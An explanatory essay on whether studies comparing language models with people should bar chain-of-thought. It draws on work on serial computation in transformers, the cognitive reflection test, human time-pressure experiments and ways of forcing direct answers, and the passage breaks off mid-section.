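# Leaving Out Chain-of-Thought and Reasoning Models When Comparing Language Models with People

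## Direct answers, written reasoning and the reasons for excluding it

Psychologists use short tests to study how people reason, understand sentences, judge what others believe and make choices. Researchers now give many of the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare their responses with people's. Some want to measure what the models can do, while others hope to use them as substitutes for human participants or as a source of hypotheses about the human mind. In either case, researchers must decide whether the model answers at once or first writes out its reasoning, sometimes at great length. Many allow only the immediate answer, arguing that the people in the comparison responded quickly and by intuition. This restriction can change how accurate and how human a model appears, and the case for it depends on details of both the model and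 the human experiment.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs all the text so far through a stack of processing layers in order and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run is called a forward pass. The software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. An answer therefore takes as many forward passes as it has tokens, so a one-token answer takes only one.

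Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Researchers first elicited it with prompts such as "Let's think step by step", and many models now produce it unprompted. Developers have also trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer and often have an effort setting that controls its length. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it.

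Written reasoning can add a lot of computation. Within a forward pass, information travels only upwards through the layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a transformer, the standard architecture, information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the token the model has just written. A model with 80 layers that answers in a single token runs 80 layers in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, each token depends on the ones before it, so the answer comes after a further 1,000 × 80 = 80,000 layer steps. This makes the longest possible chain of dependent steps about a thousand times longer.

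A layer is a rough unit because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what should count as one. They count elementary operations instead, and calculate that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family can perform at most 11,662 of them in sequence between one token and the next. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a related measure and found that it rises in close step with the number of layers across open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Counting layers is therefore good enough for a comparison as lopsided as 80 against 80,000. The 80,000 is an upper limit, since a model may spend many of its tokens restating the question.

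Theory also suggests that transformers can do only limited sequential computation without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without chain-of-thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. With T steps of chain-of-thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. These theorems apply as problems grow without limit, so they do not show that a two-sentence item from a psychology test needs more than one forward pass, and many such items do not. The link between a lack of written reasoning and little sequential computation also holds only for current designs. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that add computational steps without putting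 them into words. In those models, a missing chain-of-thought would be much weaker evidence of little sequential computation.

### Two ways to read a direct answer

The simplest way to score a direct answer is to let the model write it and check the text. The alternative is to read the probability that the model assigns to a given answer (the answer probability) without letting it write anything.

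Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used both. Their items describe an everyday event with a blank and offer two ways to fill it. For open-weight models, they subtracted the logit of the wrong option from that of the right one. A logit is the raw score that a token receives before the software converts all the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A difference of 2.2, for instance, means that the model gives the right word about nine times the probability of the wrong one, and a negative difference means that the wrong word is more probable. Generated text does not show the size of the difference, because a model that gives a word a 51% probability and a model that gives it 90% both write that word if the software always takes the likelier token. For commercial models that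 do not expose their logits, Studdiford and Lupyan had to use a cruder score, which was whether the right option appeared within the first five tokens.

Answer probability becomes awkward once a model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer then depends on which reasoning the model happened to write, and the figure that matters is an average over everything it might have written:

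P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Nobody can compute that sum exactly, because there are too many possible chains of reasoning. Reading the probability at the end of one chain does not help much either. If a chain ends with the conclusion that the glass will break, "breaks" will be close to certain as the next word, however uncertain the model's first estimate was. Researchers can instead sample many chains and count how often each answer comes out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines the probability of a final answer this way, as the share of sampled continuations that reach it, and measures the importance of a reasoning step by how much the step changes that share. Studdiford and Lupyan's test has 433 items, and direct answers need only one forward pass per item when each option is a single token. Sampling 100 chains of 1,000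 tokens for each item takes more than 43 million forward passes, and each estimated probability can still have a standard error of up to five percentage points.

### Why researchers leave reasoning out

The most intuitive argument for excluding written reasoning is that a model that writes a page of deliberation is taking a different test from people who had no chance to deliberate. Many psychological tests hurry people, which affects their responses. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that people who must wait before judging whether someone broke a rule lean more towards the rule's literal text, and it treats a reasoning model's effort setting as the nearest available counterpart to such a delay.

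Another reason comes from the psychological distinction between quick, automatic responses (System 1) and effortful deliberation (System 2). Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, likened the production of a single token to System 1, because it is automatic and the model cannot go back to re-examine a starting assumption. Written reasoning, on their account, serves as an external memory, much as a notepad does for a person solving a mathematical problem. The comparison has since become common. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) sorts models into System 1 and System 2 according to whether they respond directly or generate reasoning first. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) applies the analogy to people, describing human deliberation as "the generation of a long, explicit chain of thought", which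 time pressure or a competing task can interrupt. On this view, a direct answer is the right counterpart to an intuitive judgment, even if the experiment had no time limit.

The remaining reason for excluding written reasoning concerns measurement. A direct answer is produced at a definite point, and with an open-weight model a researcher can read both the answer probability and the internal activity at that point. Studdiford and Lupyan used this approach, prompting the model to respond only with the missing word or phrase. Their methods section explains that they read logits "to avoid potentially confounding task demands associated with interpreting the question template" and to obtain a finer measure of confidence. These are reasons for their scoring method, which leaves out written reasoning as a consequence, and they do not justify the omission by how long people had to answer.

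*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), an investigation of how models weigh sources of information, is more explicit about what such a measurement leaves out. It says its internal analysis "captures the pre-reasoning component of the processing", and it checks whether that component is representative by comparing four models with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models gave specious numbers about as much credit as plausible ones. Some scores changed, particularly Qwen3 32B's, but the main pattern held. This is a better defence than an appeal to human intuition, because an experiment can test whether the missing reasoning would change the results.

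Researchers who put people under time pressure do not always stop models from reasoning. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to decide as quickly as they could whether two letters were the same, but it also tests several models with chain-of-thought, along with three reasoning models. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning effort in their main runs but give no reason for the setting.

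### Objections and replies

The duration of a forward pass depends on the hardware, and on a fast machine a model can write a long paragraph before a person has finished reading the question. If a fair comparison meant allowing both the same number of seconds, models would have time for chain-of-thought in most experiments that hurry people. Defenders of the restriction can answer that a deadline matters because it limits how many mental steps a person can take, and that a ban on writing limits a model's steps in the same way. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it needs a way to convert human seconds into model layers, which the analogy doesn't provide. Five seconds of human thought might correspond to one forward pass or to fifty tokens of notes.

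Unrestricted reasoning is no better calibrated. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, often wrote about 1,000 tokens in response to simple control sentences that give people no trouble, which made its authors sceptical of likening such chains to human thought. A fixed allowance is a middle option between direct answers and unrestricted reasoning. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a study of 38 models, gave every reasoning model 2,400 tokens to think. This makes the reasoning models comparable with one another, but not with people.

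A large model's single pass is very different from a human glance, which weakens the analogy between direct answers and fast thinking. Hagendorff and colleagues gave people and models puzzles that invite a wrong intuitive answer. People solved 38 per cent of them, while ChatGPT-4, instructed to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, solved 88 per cent. Hagendorff and colleagues credit the model with a well-developed intuition, on the grounds that System 1 describes a kind of process rather than a level of success and that practised people also have accurate intuitions. But if the model's intuition is well developed, excluding written reasoning achieves only part of its purpose. A model's training text includes a great deal of other people's careful reasoning, and a direct answer can draw on the results without repeating the steps. An experimenter who wants to know what unreflective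 people would say therefore cannot assume that a direct answer will show it.

The broadest objection is that people may also do a good deal of silent reasoning, which an experiment that records only a button press or a typed word would not show. Hagendorff and colleagues analysed answers from 455 people, only one of whom wrote down any working. The researchers acknowledge that a person's wrong "intuitive" answer may come from faulty deliberation. Studdiford and Lupyan let participants read each scenario and press a key when they were ready to see the options. They excluded people who averaged less than a second per response but mention no upper limit.

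It is hard to stop people from deliberating. To get fast thinking from 60 participants, *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) imposed a time limit and had them work on a puzzle while they answered. Anyone who finished in under 70 per cent of the time had 10 per cent less for the questions that followed, down to a minimum of 10 seconds. Few comparisons of people and models take such measures. Asking people to think aloud would not put the two on equal terms either, because spoken reasoning leaves out well-practised steps, as *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) points out.

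A model that must answer directly uses the same number of layers for every item, whereas a person can pause over a hard one for another few seconds. This weakens the possible defence that the model also deliberates silently, in its layers. Requiring direct answers is easy to justify where people had a strict deadline, because the difference is then small, but where they worked at their own pace it places a limit on the model that they never had. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader complaint of this sort, that critics examine the performance of machines closely and give far less scrutiny to the human performance they compare it with.

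### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it shows under particular test conditions. A test can therefore hide the ability it is supposed to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble over sentences whose grammar they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to artificial systems, with examples from developmental and comparative psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference between species. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to one, but it still failed to acquire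 the grammar.

Firestone draws three guidelines for "species-fair" comparison from work on machine vision: putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Each has a counterpart in the treatment of written reasoning. Requiring a direct answer puts a human limit on the model, which is fair only if the people were under that limit too. Giving people a deadline and a distracting puzzle puts the model's limit on them. Letting the model write while people think silently adapts the task to each. Firestone suggests that networks that process an image in a single forward sweep may correspond best to fast, early vision, so experimenters could show people the images only briefly. Studies of language models could likewise change the human task more often and leave the model's as it is.

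Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, brought the same concern to language models. They use "task demand" to mean a difficulty that a test adds beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding an oddly worded question. They tested 13 open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and compared methods that impose heavier and lighter demands. They compared having the model produce an answer with checking whether it gave the right option a higher probability than the alternatives. They also compared asking the model a question about language ("which sentence is more grammatically correct?") with measuring the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences being compared.

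The lighter method generally gave better results, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammaticality, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. On those puzzles, the smallest models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, so they scored well when Hu and Frank compared only those two. However, they gave other answers a higher probability than either. Comparing only two options can therefore make a model appear to solve a puzzle when it would hardly ever write the solution.

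Hu and Frank's results support measuring probabilities directly, but they do not show whether a model should reason first. Hu and Frank left chain-of-thought to future work, and they could not test closed models because they needed token-level logits. Their concept of task demands can support either allowing or excluding written reasoning. Asking a model to discuss a sentence adds a demand that has little to do with a feel for grammar, so measuring probabilities directly is a purer test of that ability. But when a test is meant to measure working out a result in several steps, banning writing adds a demand, because the model has to compress those steps into one forward pass. Researchers have to say which ability they are testing before they call either condition fair.

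### Three questions behind one comparison

Much of the disagreement over written reasoning arises because researchers are asking different questions. Firestone separates whether a machine processes information as people do from whether it is intelligent, and both from the engineer's aim of building a capable system. For written reasoning, it helps to separate what a model can do, whether its responses resemble people's, and whether it works as people do.

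Restricting models to direct answers is hard to justify when the question is what a model can do. A correct direct answer is good evidence of ability, but a wrong one doesn't show that the model would have failed with room to write. The result may also describe a system that hardly anyone uses. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off in their current flagship models. With those models, an evaluator can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by writing the start of the model's answer.

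When a study measures human fit, meaning how closely a model's pattern of responses matches people's, errors included, a higher task score can be a worse result. A model that avoids every mistake by reasoning may fit people less well than one that makes the same mistakes they do. Direct answers do not always fit better, however. That depends on the task and on what people did with their time, so it is safest to run both conditions. Molinaro and colleagues did so after their main experiment. Step-by-step reasoning improved the models' performance but did little to change the conclusion that they choose goals differently from people.

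Whether a model works as people do is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. The evidence has to come from inside the model, and the computation behind a direct answer is far easier to analyze than the computation behind a thousand tokens of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan, for example, switched off selected attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and measured how far the model's answers then moved away from people's. Such an experiment can identify which components produce a human-like error within a single forward pass, but not whether the same components would determine the answer if the model reasoned first. Any conclusion about the human mind is also only an inference, because no one can switch off the corresponding parts of a participant's brain.

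## The cognitive reflection test and answers under time pressure

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test to separate people who answer on impulse from people who stop to check. Shane Frederick published the original three questions in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a little work. If a model's direct answers resemble fast thinking, the model ought to give the intuitive wrong answers.

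Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) wrote new questions on the same pattern. In one of them, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. If the camera costs c, the potato costs c + 1, so 2c + 1 = 1.40 and c = 0.20. The tempting answer is $0.40, which comes from subtracting $1 from $1.40 without then halving the remainder. At that price, the potato would cost $1.40 and the pair $1.80.

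The 150 reflection items were 50 price questions, 50 questions about rates of work and 50 about doubling. In a work-rate question, if seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours, four people still need seven hours to tailor four jackets, though "four hours" sounds right. In a doubling question, if a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave on day 60, the cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is 30. The researchers added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that hide a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills.

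The researchers gave all 200 questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also recruited 500 people online and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 each answered four questions, one of each kind. The researchers classified every answer to a cognitive reflection question as correct, tempting but wrong, or otherwise wrong.

### Results with and without written reasoning

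People answered 38 per cent of the reflection items correctly and gave the tempting answer to 55 per cent. The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable model in the study from before ChatGPT, understood them well enough to give the tempting answer 80 per cent of the time, and was right 5 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 59 per cent correctly and ChatGPT-4 about 96 per cent.

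Those scores are not directly comparable, because the newer models also answered in a different style. GPT-3 replied with a short phrase such as "30 days", while ChatGPT-3.5 included written reasoning in 97 per cent of its responses and ChatGPT-4 in about 85 per cent, without being asked. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore ran the test again with instructions meant to reverse these response styles. They told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, which eliminated the written reasoning (models released since then do not always comply with such a request), and they told GPT-3 to use algebra.

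ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 per cent, and its tempting answers rose from none to 10 per cent. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. GPT-3's rose from 5 to 28 per cent. The results for each kind of item are less tidy:

| Share of correct answers | Prices | Rates of work | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, no added instruction | 0% | 2% | 12% |
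| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, free to explain | 100% | 24% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, shortest answer only | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| ChatGPT-4, free to explain | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-4, shortest answer only | 84% | 80% | 100% |

ChatGPT-3.5's average barely changed without written reasoning because large changes on two of the three kinds of item offset each other. The model did worse on prices and much better on doubling, where its own algebra had apparently led it to wrong answers. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that written reasoning made no difference to this model.

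Accuracy is also a poor guide to how closely a model's answers match people's here. When GPT-3 used algebra, its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, but its other errors, which people seldom make, rose from 15 to 43 per cent. One rough measure of fit is the share of a model's answers that would have to change category to reproduce the human split of 38 per cent correct, 55 per cent tempting and 7 per cent otherwise wrong. For GPT-3 this share is 33 per cent with direct answers and 36 per cent with algebra, so reasoning made the model far more accurate without bringing its answers closer to people's. For ChatGPT-4 the share is nearly 60 per cent when the model may explain itself and 50 per cent when it may not, so banning explanations brings its answers a little closer to people's but still leaves them far apart.

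### Intuition or familiarity

Hagendorff and colleagues believe that ChatGPT-4's score of 88 per cent reflects a well-developed intuition. If so, that intuition may come from exposure to similar problems. To test whether exposure could help, they gave GPT-3 each reflection item again, preceded by up to 49 others of the same kind with their solutions. Its accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent after two examples on problems about rates of work, from 12 to 92 per cent after seven on problems about doubling, and from 0 to 78 per cent after thirty on problems about prices.

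GPT-3 needed more examples when the shortcut was harder. The answer to a rate question is the duration given in the text, the answer to a doubling question is the total minus one, and a price question takes a subtraction and a halving. Once GPT-3 had seen the pattern, it could apply all three rules without writing out any steps. ChatGPT's training may have had the same effect by accident, since the bat-and-ball problem, on which the potato and camera problems are based, is among the most widely reproduced puzzles in psychology. A model can still apply a memorised method to a reworded problem, even though the new wording keeps it from repeating a memorised answer.

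Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training data probably included enough such tasks to explain its improvement. They doubt that model size explains it, because OpenAI derived ChatGPT-3.5 from GPT-3-davinci-003 and the two are probably about equally large. The improvement might also come from the extra training in which people wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's replies. OpenAI disclosed too little about that training for outsiders to decide between the explanations.

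Success on the semantic illusions is harder to explain by a memorised method, because each question contains a different mistake. ChatGPT-4 caught 88 per cent of them and ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74 per cent, mostly without written reasoning, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3 and 26 per cent for people. The researchers checked that a model could state the relevant fact. If it named Antoni Gaudí as the architect of the Sagrada Família "in Madrid", they reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then gave the correct location. Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions raised its score from 18 to 54 per cent. That instruction warned GPT-3 about the mistakes as well as encouraging it to think, and people had no such warning, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation alone.

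Intuition and familiarity are compatible explanations, since a chess master's quick judgments also come from exposure. Later studies give some evidence on the more important question of how far the acquired skill extends beyond the puzzles that produced it. Yax and colleagues wrote new versions of the reflection test and of the Linda problem, in which people tend to judge a detailed description of someone more probable than a general one that includes it. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, their summary of the work, describes the same progression from senseless answers through tempting ones to mostly correct ones. A single worked example or a request to think step by step helped the models in the middle of this progression.

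Their other findings count against treating the models as stand-ins for people. Only a few of the dozen models came near the human rates of correct and tempting answers. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, which suggests that a model could match the human average but reach it in a different way. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also performed differently when the researchers retested them a few months later. Yax and colleagues presented the questions identically to people and models, but identical wording does not give both the same opportunity to work out an answer.

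*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) included the reflection test in a larger set of measures and found that advanced models lean towards rational thinking more than people do. Part of the evidence comes from questionnaires about thinking style, which are weaker evidence than a test with right answers. On one questionnaire, several models expressed a stronger preference for rational thinking than people did, but every model except GPT-4 also expressed a stronger inclination to intuition. Such mixed self-descriptions are little help in predicting how a model will answer the potato and camera problems.

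*The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) gives more direct evidence of what the models have learned, though it uses riddles instead of the reflection test. It tested nine models and 100 people on genuine riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models did worse on the imitations, while the people did worse on the genuine riddles. About 91 per cent of the models' errors on the imitations came from inventive reasoning where none was needed. A model that has learned to expect a trick whenever a question has a certain form would make this mistake, and it would also score well on a reflection test, where every question has a trick. This makes the familiarity explanation more plausible for the reflection items but does not prove it.

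### What the people were allowed to do

Hagendorff and colleagues mention no time limit for their participants, who answered online, and nothing in the procedure limited how long they could think. Only the models faced a restriction, and how much this matters depends on whether the people or the models did better.

ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than people even under the restriction. Loosening it could only have widened the gap, so that finding is safe. GPT-3 was less accurate than people, and the missing reasoning may be part of the explanation. It scored 5 per cent with short replies, while people, who could check their arithmetic, scored 38 per cent. When GPT-3 used algebra, the gap shrank from 33 points to 10. The finding that GPT-3 was more prone to intuitive errors than people therefore partly reflects the test conditions.

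The human score also doesn't measure intuition alone, because some of the answers may come from silent deliberation. It varies with the participants and the setting too. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* reports that students averaged 68 per cent on bat-and-ball problems in an online questionnaire and 87 per cent in person, with pen and paper. The second figure is about the same as ChatGPT-4's 84 per cent on price questions without explanation. The sessions differed in other ways, so the 19-point difference can't be attributed to pen and paper alone. But the choice of participants and setting can change the human score more than the ban on explanation changed ChatGPT-4's.

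### People under a real deadline

On the traditional account, people facing a deadline should have only the tempting answer, because reaching the right one takes slow deliberation. Some evidence fits this. *Slower is not always better* found that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem took longer than those who gave the tempting answer. The Chinese students also gave significantly more tempting answers under time pressure.

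But psychologists now dispute that account. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) calls its central assumption "exclusivity", the idea that intuition cannot produce the answer credited to deliberation. Early experiments with deadlines supported this assumption, but large replications often found small effects or none. De Neys cites an analysis of many experiments on generosity in which limiting people's deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only 3.1 per cent on average. If deadlines change people's answers this little in some areas, a model's written reasoning and a person's extra seconds may not serve the same function.

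The two-response experiment tests the assumption more directly. People first give the answer that comes to mind, under a deadline and often while holding something in memory, and then answer again with unlimited time. Bago and De Neys ran four such experiments in *Fast logic?* and found that people often gave the correct answer at the first stage. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) applied the method to the bat-and-ball problem in seven studies, and the results also cast doubt on the idea that sound reasoning must correct a faulty intuition. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarizes this research as showing that time pressure and memory load reduce analytical answers only slightly, and that most people who end with such an answer began with it.

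Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, used the method to test 62 people on 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Each trial showed the first sentence of the problem for two seconds and then, for another two seconds, a grid with four crosses to memorise. Then the whole problem appeared with four possible answers, and the person had five seconds to choose one, roughly the time it takes to read the problem. After picking out the memorised grid from four alternatives, the person saw the problem again and answered it with no time limit. The researchers discarded the trials on which someone missed the deadline or forgot the grid, about 11 per cent of the total, because those people might have been deliberating at the first stage.

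Of the 62 participants, 38 stayed wrong at both stages throughout. Inattention alone does not explain their errors, because the group chose correctly 97 per cent of the time at the first stage on 50 control problems whose tempting answer was correct. Another 10 started out wrong but understood the problem before the twentieth trial. The remaining 14 gave a correct final answer on their first trial and mostly stayed correct.

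The claim that correct answers are intuitive needs qualifying, because only five of the people who succeeded answered correctly at both stages from the outset. Most of the others first reached the right answer when they had time to think, and after one or two such successes they also gave it within five seconds. They found the method by deliberating and became faster at it with practice. GPT-3 similarly improved when given worked examples, but the people had no solutions to copy and received no feedback on their answers.

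These results suggest that ChatGPT-4 would look less human if it were compared with a matched human group. Hagendorff and colleagues gave each person one question of each kind, so their participants had no chance to become fast at the method through practice. With five seconds to answer and a grid to remember, they would probably have scored well below 38 per cent, which would have widened the gap with ChatGPT-4's 88 per cent without explanation. The analogy with fast thinking therefore predicts the wrong result on the test that psychologists use to illustrate fast thinking.

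Even a strict deadline does not guarantee that a person's first answer is free of deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* used a six-second limit in one two-response study. In the next, it cut the limit to 5.5 seconds and gave people a harder pattern to remember, because no known time limit or memory load rules out deliberation. Researchers who want to match a model's direct answer to human intuition therefore have no agreed deadline to use.

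### Time pressure when no answer is tempting

On the cognitive reflection test, a hurried person can fall back on an easy answer, so time pressure can seem to change the method people use. Many reasoning problems have no such answer. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Prystawski and Goodman tested what hurried people do on problems like these.

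Participants saw a machine with five coloured lights in a chain. Each pair of neighbouring lights was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. People practised on neighbouring pairs until their predictions were nearly perfect, then predicted one light from another for every pair, including pairs they had never seen together. One group of 81 had five seconds per prediction, and another 81 had no time limit. Both groups were told not to take notes, which is an unusually close human counterpart to barring a language model from written reasoning.

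Prystawski and Goodman found that a time limit lowered people's accuracy on pairs at every distance. The odds of a correct answer were about 7.8 times as high without the limit. They had expected hurried people to manage the neighbouring pairs and guess on the distant ones, which need several steps, but the drop was no larger for distant pairs and, if anything, slightly larger for neighbouring ones.

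They explain this by assuming that hurried people still take every step but make more mistakes at each. If p is the chance of an error at one step, and n is the number of steps between the two lights, then the chance of a correct answer is the chance of an even number of errors, because each light has only two states and two errors cancel out:

P(correct) = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

With a 10 per cent error rate per step, accuracy is 90 per cent for one step and about 70 per cent for four. With a 25 per cent error rate, it is 75 per cent for one step and 53 per cent for four, which is close to guessing. Hurrying raises the error rate, p, but does not change the number of steps.

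To show how this might work, the researchers trained small eight-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs. They had each model predict every light along the path in turn, and imitated haste by reading the prediction from an earlier layer. Predictions from layer 4 showed a pattern like the hurried group's, and those from layer 6 showed one like the unhurried group's. Reading from an earlier layer shortens the computation behind each intermediate step, whereas a ban on written reasoning removes the steps and leaves each forward pass whole. If Prystawski and Goodman are right about people under pressure, the early readout imitates haste better than the ban does, because those people did not skip the intermediate steps.

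The evidence for their account is limited. The researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from people who were still thinking. They also acknowledge that the deadline could have produced the same results by interrupting careful reasoning. The unhurried group was also fairly quick, with a median response time of 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 in the hurried group. A study without a time limit may therefore still record fairly quick answers, and only the response times can show whether it did.

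### Telling a model to hurry

Some researchers don't change the model's computation and only tell it that time is short. The most careful test of this is *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026), a newer version of the rule-breaking study mentioned earlier. It uses stories in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. If a flat has a no-shoes rule to keep the floor clean, someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks only the wording, and someone with filthy bare feet defeats only the purpose. The human comparison is the experiment in which some people had four seconds to answer and others had to wait fifteen. Waiting moved people towards a rule's wording and away from its purpose.

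The models read a reminder either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen. They produced a single token under both reminders, so the reminder could not change how much computation they did. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B judged the cases the same way under both reminders, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus changed some of their judgments. When a case violated only the wording of a rule, Gemini called it a violation 54 per cent of the time under the four-second reminder and 70 per cent under the fifteen-second one, while Claude did so 89 and 98 per cent of the time. People's judgments shift in the same direction. When a case violated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's judgments did not change and Claude's shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

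Four newer and smaller models responded to the reminders. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the reminder to reflect, which people did not. These effects often depended on how the instructions were worded. Nunes and colleagues regard the models that ignored the reminder as more competent, since a deadline that does not actually limit a model should not affect its judgment, but ignoring the reminder is a failure if the aim is to match people. A model that does shift as people do may only be reproducing what it has read about hurried people, so a match cannot show that it was thinking fast.

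People in the delayed group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph. Nunes and colleagues dropped this requirement for the models because it might have prompted chain-of-thought. The human "slow" condition therefore combined waiting with writing, and the models did neither.

In a further experiment they removed the reminders and instead ran five reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. Most showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to a rule's wording as effort rose, whereas a delay leads people to give it more. Even this is an uncertain test of deliberation, because in a small follow-up at high effort Sonnet returned visible reasoning with only 3 of 24 responses.

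Asking for speed has somewhat more effect on models that are free to write. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once with the same request plus a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The added sentence shortened responses by an average of 10.6 per cent on common-sense questions, 8.4 per cent on school mathematics and 5.5 per cent on graduate-level science. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and mostly rose on the science questions.

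Telling a model that the user is in a hurry is a poor imitation of human time pressure. The five-second limit in Prystawski and Goodman's experiment cut people's median response time by about 30 per cent and made them much less accurate. The hurried models shortened their output by far less and lost no accuracy. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, still wrote more than 6,300 tokens per science question when told that the user was in a hurry.

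Wang and colleagues also built a task in which a model had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before time ran out. The model moved one square at a time, and every token of reasoning used up time, at a rate such as five seconds per 500 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as the deadline approached, but not when they were looking for treasure with no time limit. Qwen 2.5 72B, which wrote little throughout, barely changed. A token clock limits a model's reasoning without forbidding it, which is closer to what a deadline does to a person.

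## Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

An evaluator can request a direct answer by telling the model to give the shortest possible answer, as Hagendorff and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The model still writes the whole reply and may work through the problem first anyway. The evaluator can instead force a direct answer by writing its opening into the model's reply and cutting the reply off a few tokens later, which leaves no room for reasoning.

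Researchers seldom force a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of how much different models gain from chain-of-thought or similar techniques. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer, because the researchers running the comparison had only asked for the answer alone, shown examples with bare answers, or posed the question with no instruction. In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues reported an experiment that measured how much this matters.

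### How to force an answer

They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The questions came from four standard benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages). They ran HotpotQA only after analysing the other three, as a check on their conclusions. They also repeated the experiment with six larger models of up to 675 billion parameters, and with Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off.

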